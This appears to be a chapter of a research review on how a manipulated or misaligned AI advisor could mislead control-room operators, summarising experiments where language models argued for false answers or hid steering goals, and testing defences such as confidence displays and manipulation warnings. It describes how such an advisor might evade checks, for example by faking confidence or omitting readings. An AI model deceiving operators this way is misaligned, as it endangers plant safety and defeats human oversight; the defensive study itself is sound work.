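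People discount good evidence when they have a plausible reason to. At Three Mile Island, a high temperature in the pipe behind the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. The presidential commission on the accident found that the operators had dismissed the reading because they believed the valves had been leaking for weeks. Nobody had deceived them, but a manipulated advisor could give operators a similar reason to dismiss evidence.

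A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a relief valve is open. A working temperature sensor reads high 90% of the time when the valve is open and 5% of the time when it is closed. If the sensor reads high, the chance that the valve is open becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

Now suppose the advisor says that the sensor is faulty and reads high 90% of the time whatever the valve does. If the operator thinks there is an even chance that this is true, the probability of a high reading with the valve closed rises from 5% to 47.5%, halfway between 5% and 90%. The chance that the valve is open is then only

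(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.475) ≈ 17%

The operator has seen the contradictory reading and reasoned correctly about it, but an explanation the operator only half believes has still removed most of the reading's value as a warning.

A French and Israeli experiment with eight airline crews used a simple version of this tactic. *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (Ministère de la Transition écologique, 2023) reports that one of the five simulated attacks was a text message that appeared to come from the airline's dispatchers. It gave a lower figure for the aircraft's weight and attributed the change to an error. The crew already had the correct weight from before the flight, but the message gave them a reason to discard it. They could ask the dispatchers for confirmation or keep the original, safer figure.

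A manipulated advisor could also exploit operators' fear of attacks. The Halden operator began to doubt other information after hearing about a possible attack. An advisor might create the same doubt by falsely claiming that a cyberattack had caused the readings that contradicted its advice. Operators who worry more about attacks would be more likely to believe this claim.

In other respects, false advice may be easier to resist than a false reading. Operators can ignore an advisor and work from the procedures, as many participants did in the formaldehyde plant experiments, but they can't run a plant without its instruments. They can also check the advisor's explanation. If the explanation is that a sensor is faulty, they can ask the maintenance team or send someone to read a local gauge. Checking takes time, though, and operators have to doubt the explanation enough to do it.

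An attacker who controlled both the advisor and the instruments could make the screens agree with the advice, which might leave no discrepancy to explain. The operator would then have to rely on independent information, such as an unexpected noise from a pump.

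## Experiments with AI advisors told to mislead

Unlike a falsified gauge, a language model can explain a wrong number and respond to an operator who doubts it. In 2025 and 2026, several teams told language models to argue for wrong answers or pursue a hidden aim, and measured how many people followed the advice. The participants were students and online volunteers rather than operators, but the advice was bad on purpose, unlike the wrong diagnoses in most of the laboratory experiments.

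### An advisor that is wrong every time

The fullest study is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size (the answer is day 9). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. It was instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and was allowed to say false things.

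The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

The first experiment had 123 psychology students, who learned the correct answer after every conversation. Their fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. They adopted the advisor's answer 95% of the time if the advisor had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. Whether the advisor's fifth answer was true or false made no significant difference.

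Unsure people sometimes change their answer anyway, so these percentages need a baseline. Jones and colleagues put the chance of a switch at

(1 − *c*) / 2

where *c* is the participant's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no confidence at all switches half the time. With the low confidence in this experiment, the baseline averaged 40%. An advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row still beat it by about 20 percentage points.

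Trust fell as the errors accumulated. When the always-wrong advisor disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose in the fifth, probably because participants were less sure of that question.

A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The track record then made no difference. Participants adopted the advisor's fifth answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

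The third experiment, with 420 students, made the advisor's task harder. The fifth question was now one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. About half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message that presented the wrong answer as correct. The table shows how many participants gave up their correct answer.

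| Form of the advice | Correct answers revealed after each question? | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | No | 19% | 16% |

The 67% result comes from the condition closest to an attack in which a compromised advisor works normally until the attack begins. These participants had seen the advisor proved right four times, and two thirds of them then gave up something they knew on its advice. Only 38% did so without that proof. Jones and colleagues stress that trust in the advisor starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained, but with about 50 people in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

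Feedback protects people against an advisor that is often wrong, but it may make them more vulnerable to one that is wrong only once. Operators get this kind of feedback whenever they follow a good recommendation and see the alarm clear.

The deception was also quick, with conversations in the first experiment lasting 1.2 minutes on average and containing about six messages. Many control-room upsets leave operators enough time for a conversation of that length.

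### Noticing a falsehood and still trusting its source

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who never learned the correct answers adopted the advisor's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. But those who had heard four falsehoods were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation than those who had heard four truths. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. An operator might likewise reject one odd recommendation and then follow the next.

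Even participants who knew that the advisor kept getting things wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong advisor rated the likelihood that it was making mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that somebody had told it to mislead them at 5.9. The air traffic controllers and nuclear operators who saw false readings had similar difficulty. A crew that mistakes sabotage for a software fault might report the fault and keep using the advisor for everything else.

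When the models defended a false answer to a participant who disagreed, they conceded in 11% of the conversations, and they rarely won the participant over afterward. Nearly half of all concessions concerned the sourdough question, which anybody can settle by counting back one day from day 10. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, did not concede once in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then, but that explains only part of the change. A newer model may therefore not back down when operators challenge it.

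### Hidden aims in everyday advice

An advisor can also steer people without defending a plainly false statement. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions with four options each. In the financial scenarios, for example, they had to choose a fitness tracker. One option suited the buyer's needs, one was probably a scam, one cost too much, and one looked cheap but required a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. For some participants, GPT-4o had secret instructions to promote one of the bad options.

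With the manipulative model, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of the financial cases, compared with 28% for the neutral model. The abstract gives 36% for the neutral model, which still leaves a gap of about 25 points. In scenarios about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the rates were 42% and 13%. Most people found the manipulative model helpful. Only 13% of those in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but nobody had asked them directly.

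A third version of the model also had a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency, but it was no better at producing harmful switches than the version with only the hidden aim.

These choices had no consequences, but similar effects appear when money is involved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had only a covert goal, with instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

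On investments, both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and led more people to stake bonus money on the strategy they had chosen. The results were weaker for public policy and weakest for supplements, where the version without tactics strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. Because the results varied by topic, it is risky to predict an effect on operators from any one topic.

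When the model was told to use manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, 30% of its responses contained one, compared with 9% when it was not. The extra tactics made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. An operator who checked each statement for accuracy, or watched for pressure and flattery, could therefore miss that the advisor was steering them. For example, an advisor could mention every benefit of a switching action but omit that it would overload a power line.

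*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from conversations with 1,035 people who asked for everyday advice. When the AI had a harmful hidden incentive, the odds that a person's belief would move in the harmful direction roughly doubled. Existing methods for detecting manipulative language barely predicted how far a belief would move. This is a problem for tools such as DISARM, an interface that flags manipulative tactics (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026).

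AI advisors can mislead people even when those people are paid for correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers and told them that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for successful persuasion. When the partner argued for the wrong one of two answers, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Some would have chosen it anyway, but Claude's deception made people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone. Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on.

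True claims may be somewhat more persuasive than false ones, but not reliably. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a model arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief, on average, about as much as a model arguing against one lowered it. But very large changes, of 40 points or more, were more common when the model argued against the theory (16% of participants) than when it argued for it (7%).

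In all of these experiments, somebody told the model to mislead or gave it a hidden aim, as an attacker might. A misaligned model would not need the instruction. The experiments show how people respond once a model tries to mislead them, but not how often a model would try to on its own.

### Trusted advice that changed nothing

One study seems to suggest the opposite. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 572 people took part in an experiment about a £97 lottery prize. About 420 of them decided how they would split the prize with a malaria charity if they won, and the rest served as human advisors. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with a human advisor, and some had no advice.

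People rated the AI as considerably more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors. However, they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed an effect of several pounds, but probably not one as large as those in the studies with hidden aims.

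The most likely reason is that this AI wasn't instructed to promote a particular choice. It was given a description of the decision and told to stay on topic. In 87% of the conversations it affirmed what the person was doing or planned to do, compared with 47% for the human advisors. The amounts it suggested averaged about £37, and the human advisors' averaged £36. Two advisors who recommend the same thing should have about the same effect, even if people trust one much more.

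The decision also differed because how much to give away is a matter of preference, and people who had stated a preference before the conversation mostly kept to it. Jones and colleagues used questions with correct answers that many participants did not know. An operator who asks which valve has failed is in much the same position. The donation study is therefore good evidence that trust alone doesn't change behaviour, but it provides little evidence about an advisor that uses this trust to promote a particular action.

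It also reports that people who found their advisor more agreeable judged it less manipulative. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a manipulated advisor could avoid suspicion by agreeing with operators whenever the outcome was irrelevant to its goal.

### What a conversation adds to a checklist

Unlike an electronic checklist, which shows everyone the same line, a conversational advisor can give reasons, answer doubts and adapt to the person. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect of these abilities. Across all groups, 42% of participants gave up their correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message.

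The 25-point difference cannot be attributed to a single ability, because the message gave no reasons and participants could not reply to it. Separating the effect of giving reasons from that of answering replies would require a third group that read a full explanation but could not ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues did something similar with cards that gave arguments but no replies. Conversations worked better than the cards for investments and policy, which suggests that answering doubts adds something. But the model and the cards used different arguments, which may explain some of the difference.

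Evidence on whether it helps for an AI to adapt to the person is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which AI messages tailored to the reader's psychological profile were much more persuasive than generic ones, and another in which personalisation had only a small effect. Sabour and colleagues gave personality scores to all three versions of their model, including the neutral one, so their results cannot show whether the scores helped.

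In a control room, knowing an operator's personality may help a misleading advisor less than knowing what the operator has already seen. An advisor with access to the display logs could avoid any claim that an open screen would contradict. None of these experiments tested that kind of adaptation.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed. When the advisor flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had begun. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. GPT-5 flattered much less often than GPT-4.5 but was still highly persuasive.

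### From the chat window to the control room

Participants could not check what the models told them. Jones and colleagues excluded people who consulted outside sources, Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window. These experiments therefore measure how persuasive a model is when people cannot check its claims. Operators have instruments, which should help a great deal against invented facts. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the conversations in which the models argued for a false answer contained at least one false statement.

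A manipulated advisor would have to keep operators from checking its advice or explain away what they found. No one has yet tested whether a model can talk people out of a check they could make. An experiment could have people talk with a misleading model while they run the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used, whose software logs every reading a person opens.

Expertise probably protects operators more than it protected these participants. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". Participants who were right were harder to mislead when they were more confident. According to a statistical model of the four experiments, the AI would mislead 82% of those who were 50% confident in a correct answer and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Operators will probably be right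 and confident in an upset they have often practised, but in an unfamiliar one they would be closer to the students who were guessing.

Written procedures give a control-room crew a second source of advice that doesn't change when somebody argues with it. The participants in these experiments had no such source. Procedures would protect a crew less if it asked the AI advisor which one applied.

Participants also faced the advisor alone. In a control room, a colleague might spot the error but would still have to persuade the operator. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 263 people took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. When the advisor argued for a false answer in the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the human advisors 33%. The human advisors knew little about the questions and wrote much shorter messages. An experienced operator pointing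 at a gauge should therefore be far more convincing. None of the experiments put a truthful colleague and a misleading AI in the same conversation.

The stakes for participants were also low. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and the purchases in the study by Sabour and colleagues were imaginary. People responsible for a reactor or a crowded airspace have much stronger reasons to be careful, but also to act quickly.

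## Trials of interface designs

People who talked with the misleading models had little more than a chat window to judge them by. A control room could instead show an AI advisor's diagnosis without a recommended action, for example, or ask operators for their own diagnosis first. Researchers have tried several such designs, mostly with systems that made unintended errors. A design that works against unintended errors can fail against a manipulated advisor if it relies on information the advisor supplies.

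### Diagnoses and commands

A status display shows what is wrong, such as a failed pressure controller in a chemical plant, while a command display shows what to do about it, such as the new setting for the nitrogen valve. With a command display, operators don't have to work out the action from the diagnosis, but they also lose a chance to notice inconsistencies.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in the icing experiment that Cummings later cited. Ice can make either the wing or the tail of an aircraft stall, which means it suddenly loses much of its lift. Pilots generally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tail stall by raising the nose and retracting the flaps, so mistaking one for the other can make things worse.

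*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a trial in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator also shook as an iced aircraft would, so pilots had some evidence that did not come from the aid.

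In Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots dealing with icing, the stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong. The rates with an aid combine results from a status display and a command display. Wrong information did more harm as a command than as a status report, and more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Even with the status display, pilots who received wrong information did worse than with no aid.

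The stall rates give a rough idea of how accurate such an aid must be. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, it breaks even when

18*a* + 89(1 − *a*) = 30

which gives *a* ≈ 83%. At 70%, the average stall rate would be about 39%, so these pilots would have done better without the aid. The real threshold may be higher than 83%, because pilots might trust a more accurate aid more and so suffer more from its remaining errors.

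Sarter and Schroeder conclude that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields, including process control. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, make an exception for problems that need an immediate response, where the benefit of a command may outweigh the occasional wrong action. That exception is reasonable when the aid's errors are unintentional, but with a manipulated advisor it would bring back commands in the emergencies where bad advice can do the most damage.

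A manipulated advisor could also put a false diagnosis on a status display, which would lead a competent operator to the wrong action. But showing only the diagnosis does block one kind of tampering. In the formaldehyde plant's advisor, changing the value of a single action produced a wrong recommendation while the diagnosis stayed correct. An operator who saw only the diagnosis would have taken the action from the written procedure instead. To mislead that operator, the attacker would have to falsify the diagnosis, which the plant's readings can reveal as false.

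This protection is hard to maintain in a conversation, because an operator can ask the advisor what to do. Software would have to enforce it by limiting what the advisor can display. Tools such as GridOptions are a compromise, in which the operator chooses from several plans but the tool produces the list.

### Confidence shown case by case

An operator who knows only that an advisor is right 80% of the time can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Displaying the system's confidence in each case is supposed to help.

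The icing figures show how much such a display could help. An aid with 80% accuracy falls short of the break-even point, and pilots who always followed it would stall in about 32% of cases. But if it were right 95% of the time in easy cases and 65% in hard ones, and both were equally common, pilots could follow it only in the easy cases and rely on themselves in the hard ones. They would then stall in about 22% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, or 26% overall, so the aid would become useful without being any more accurate.

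McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid that used a neural network. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

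The reversals are particularly relevant to control rooms, where operators can undo many actions if they notice the problem in time. An operator can see on the line's meter within seconds that a switching action has made an overload worse, but has much less warning when a pump overheats slowly.

The display works only if the confidence figure is accurate. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence are right. A compromised model could be well calibrated in normal operation and then assign 98% confidence to the one harmful recommendation. Operators who had learned to check only low-confidence advice would be least likely to check this recommendation. Under the verification rule, the false figure lowers their estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong.

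The lie would not be obvious from the record either. Among 200 recommendations made with 95% confidence, one would expect about ten errors, give or take three, so one planted error would not stand out. A misaligned model might not need to lie about every case, since it could lead operators to reject good advice by understating its confidence in it.

Engineers could instead calculate the confidence figure outside the advisor, for example by measuring how far the current plant state is from the states in the training data. This would catch some attacks that give the model unfamiliar inputs, but it would not help if the attacker had trained the model to fail in an ordinary plant state.

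### Giving an answer before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before they see or accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs online in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People either gave an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation at once. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

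In the later puzzle experiment by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, timed participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed less of the bad advice but took about a third longer per puzzle. An operator whose congestion plan is due tomorrow can easily spare the extra time, but an air traffic controller watching two aircraft converge may not be able to.

What people know when they give their first answer also matters. In Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, online participants decided whether a probe should attempt to land on Mars. They looked at six charts of a proposed landing path, gave a decision, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final decision. Unlike a control group, some participants first saw the landing conditions, which were the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust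 storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.

In one part of the experiment, 90 people worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time and failed in a particular kind of weather. Participants who knew which weather it failed in agreed with it significantly less often when it was wrong (*p* = 0.0006). They still agreed with it around 40% of the time in those cases, although some may have reached the wrong decision on their own. Their agreement with its correct verdicts did not fall. The task took them more effort and was more mentally demanding, and it had no time limit.

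Half of the participants also had to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain before they decided. This made the task more demanding but did not significantly affect agreement with wrong verdicts. So an interface that gives operators relevant information they lack may help more than one that makes them click through every reading.

The AI also gave the participants with the extra information an assessment of the landing conditions, which was always correct, even when its recommendation about landing was wrong. These participants could therefore notice when the AI recommended landing in conditions it had just described as risky. Operators may not have this advantage, because a manipulated advisor would presumably give an assessment that matched its recommendation.

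Everyone in the Mars experiment gave a first answer before seeing the verdict, so the results cannot show how much that step contributed. The main reason to use this step against a manipulated advisor is that operators base their first diagnosis on instruments and training, neither of which the advisor controls if the instruments are sound.

A manipulated advisor can still try to change an operator's judgement after the operator has answered. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, and they gave up correct answers far more often after a conversation than after a one-line message. Answering first evidently protects people less when the advisor can argue with them.

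A control room could limit the advisor's opportunity to argue with the operator. When their diagnoses differ, the interface could direct the operator to the readings that would distinguish between the two, using a list engineers had prepared in advance, and keep the chat closed until the operator had checked them. It could also withhold the operator's diagnosis from the advisor, so that a misleading model could not tailor its argument against it. Researchers do not appear to have tested either measure.

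### Evidence next to the advice

The designs so far change when or how the advice appears, whereas evidence displays give the operator something to compare the advice with. The simplest evidence display is an ordinary dashboard of charts and tables, which many companies are considering supplementing or replacing with a conversational assistant.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a dashboard with an assistant built on a language model. Each of 134 people who make decisions in industry used one of the two to complete three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The assistant reduced mental workload overall and saved time on the easier tasks, but both benefits shrank as the tasks became harder. Participants were not consistently more accurate with either interface, and they did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions.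 Figliè and colleagues recommend combining a conversational assistant with a graphical overview and evidence that people can verify.

The experiment measured whether people intended to rely on the interface again, not how they responded to wrong advice. But the difference between the two formats matters for manipulation, because an assistant can hide a reading by not mentioning it, and the operator has no particular reason to ask. A dashboard keeps the reading in view, provided it receives its data directly from the instruments. A company that replaced its dashboards because operators found the assistant easier on routine tasks would lose this protection on difficult tasks.

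Advisors that draw on documents, such as the assistants that search a nuclear plant's records, usually offer citations as evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed version for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. The system divides both the answer and the papers into individual claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support. It also marks claims in the papers that the answer leaves out, which ordinary citations do not reveal.

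In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers edited texts written by a language model, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but their confidence in the edited text and their reliance on the model's wording did not change significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that lack of time and mental effort kept participants from acting on their doubts. Participants liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered.

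This result is less clear because of how reliance was measured. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used the normalised Levenshtein distance, which counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, relative to the length of the text. Changing "open valve 3" to "open valve 5" replaces one of 12 characters, a distance of about 8%. Somebody who corrected the one dangerous word in a recommendation would therefore appear to have accepted nearly all of it. With only 26 people, the test could also have missed a moderate change.

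Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. This is some reason to prefer a link to the relevant procedure over the advisor's explanation of its recommendation.

Whether PaperTrail's approach would work against a manipulated advisor depends on which software does the matching. PaperTrail uses language models to extract the claims. If a plant used the advisor's own model for this, an attacker who controlled the model could also remove the marks that would reveal the manipulation. A separate system would be much harder to fool, because it would compare the advice with documents that the advisor did not write. But it could check only what those documents contain, which does not include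 the current position of a valve.

People may not take in independent evidence even when they have it. The students who repaired the wrong fault in the simulated space capsule had often opened every reading they needed. A control-room display would probably work better if it highlighted the one reading that contradicts the advice instead of showing ten and leaving the operator to compare them with the advice.

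### Warnings about manipulation

DISARM, the interface that flags manipulative tactics, is one of the few designs that researchers have tested on deliberately bad advice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people chose an everyday topic they felt unsure about and discussed it with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, that had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For instance, it nudged people who asked about managing their money towards high-risk decisions.

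About half of the participants saw a notice after the model's third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply showed the kind of pressure it contained (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase, explained the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve. An earlier version showed these details in a permanent side panel, but the 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it. This finding is relevant to the design of similar tools for control-room operators, whose screens are already crowded.

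On a scale of 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the model's target without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who got the warnings also rated the advice as more biased and were less willing to act on it. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

Most participants did not openly turn against the model. In the group with warnings, about 40% of participants' messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% questioned the model's motives. Only 21 of 1,927 messages asked for sources or proof. People can apparently discount advice while staying polite. An operator who did the same might avoid the harmful action but never report the problem to the next shift.

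After the conversation, the researchers told the participants that the model had been manipulating them and what its aim was. The participants then rated the advice again. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the advice | No warnings, before reveal | No warnings, after reveal | Warnings, before reveal | Warnings, after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
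| Biased | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Would act on it | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Both groups thought less of the advice after learning the truth, but they still differed. People who had received no warnings were more willing to act on the advice after the reveal than the warned group had been before it. They may have found some of the suggestions sensible, or the conversation may have left an impression that the reveal did not remove. Participants did not rate their original belief again after the reveal, so it is unknown how much of the 15-point shift remained.

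If a company discovers that an advisor was tampered with, telling operators may not be enough to make them abandon the diagnoses they formed with its help. Operators may need to recheck those diagnoses using other information.

The experience also lowered people's trust in AI assistants in general. Both groups became less comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it, which is arguably healthy. But the belief that assistants act in their users' interests fell significantly only among those who had seen the warnings. Warnings about one advisor could therefore make operators less willing to use another that works well.

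The experiment can't show how much good advice people would reject after false warnings, because every participant talked to a manipulative model. Testing this would have required an honest model with occasional false warnings. The experiment also had no group that received only a general notice. The notice alone might account for much of the benefit, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a trial in which simple, permanent disclaimers were effective. A permanent notice in a control room would cost little, but operators might stop noticing it after a few weeks.

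The most serious obstacle is that the warnings came from the model's own plans. Before each reply, the model wrote down which tactic and which hidden aim it was about to use, and DISARM displayed this plan. No attacker would provide one. The researchers also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, using a language model as a classifier, and compared its labels with those of two people who had read 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.35 to 0.49 between the two people, but only 0.01 to 0.11 between the classifier and the people.

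Even a better classifier might miss the advice that matters most to operators, because a model can influence people without using the tactics the classifier detects, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. For control rooms, it would make more sense to test the recommendation itself, for example in a separate grid simulation, and warn the operator when the predicted result is harmful.

The following table compares the designs. The figures come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the designs against each other.

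| Design | Measured effect on following wrong advice | Cost to the use of good advice | Dependence on the advisor's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status display instead of commands | Less harm from wrong information, but still worse than no aid | The operator must work out the action, which may be too slow in an emergency | High, because a false diagnosis leads to a wrong action |
| Confidence shown case by case | Fewer stalls overall; no separate figure for wrong advice | No separate figure for good advice | Very high if the advisor supplies the figure |
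| Own answer before the advice | 44% of bad advice followed instead of 59% under a timer | About 14 seconds more per puzzle; accuracy no lower | Low at first, higher if the advisor can argue afterwards |
| Information about the situation before the advice | Significantly less agreement with wrong verdicts | More effort; no loss of agreement with correct verdicts | Low if the information is independent |
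| Dashboard instead of a conversational assistant | Not tested | Higher workload, and slower on easier tasks | Low if the data bypass the advisor |
| Claim-by-claim evidence (PaperTrail) | Lower trust, but no significant change in how much text people edited | A cluttered screen; effect on good advice not tested separately | Low only if separate software matches the claims |
| Warnings about manipulation (DISARM) | Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the harmful aim instead of 15.3 | Not tested with an honest advisor | Very high in the tested version, which used the model's own plan |

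## Trials of training and instructions

Training changes how operators work rather than what the display shows. A manipulated advisor can falsify its confidence figures, but it can't alter what operators learned before the shift unless it was also involved in their training. It is hard to tell whether a course has worked, because people can feel more capable afterward without catching more errors.

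### Practice with an aid that fails

One way to prepare people for bad advice is to let the aid fail while they are still learning to use it. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tried this with 24 people in the space-capsule simulation (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). All of them heard that the aid might fail, but only some received wrong diagnoses in training, and those people checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. About a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, but that is only about five people, too few to show whether the practice made this error less common. The later experiment by Manzey and colleagues is better evidence that it would, because one early failure reduced how often people followed wrong diagnoses by about three quarters. However, that failure came during the work itself, not in training.

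Bahner and colleagues wanted to know whether practice with one kind of failure protects people against another. They analysed data from 23 engineering students in the same simulation. In training, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults for about half the students, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The others practised with an aid that never failed, but heard the same warning that it could. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid failed to announce two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

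| Measure | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Necessary readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

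The practice made students watch the plant more closely when the aid was silent, but it did not protect them from the aid's wrong diagnosis. They seem to have learned to distrust the aid's alarms but not its diagnoses. Students who had only received a warning caught up with those who had practiced after one real miss. Operators could also learn from a miss on the job, but a manipulated advisor's first miss may already cause the damage.

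Another experiment had a similar result. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an aid that either always worked, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, those who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

A training course would therefore have to include a failure of each of the advisor's functions. That is manageable for an aid that raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis. A conversational advisor can also give a false explanation, an inflated confidence figure or an invented deadline, and an attacker would presumably choose a failure the crew had not rehearsed. Researchers do not appear to have tested training in which the aid defends its wrong diagnosis when the trainee objects.

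### Briefings about errors

Simulator time is expensive, so a briefing that worked as well would be useful. Skitka's experiment comparing pairs with individuals also compared three briefings. The first told students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and the second told them that they must. The third also told them that they must check, explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to avoid them.

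Students who were told they could check the directives followed 64% of the wrong ones. Those told they must check followed 55%, which was not a significant improvement, and those who learned about the errors followed 43%. Adding "Verify" to each directive on the screen had no significant effect. None of the briefings reduced omission errors, perhaps because an unannounced event gives people no cue to start checking.

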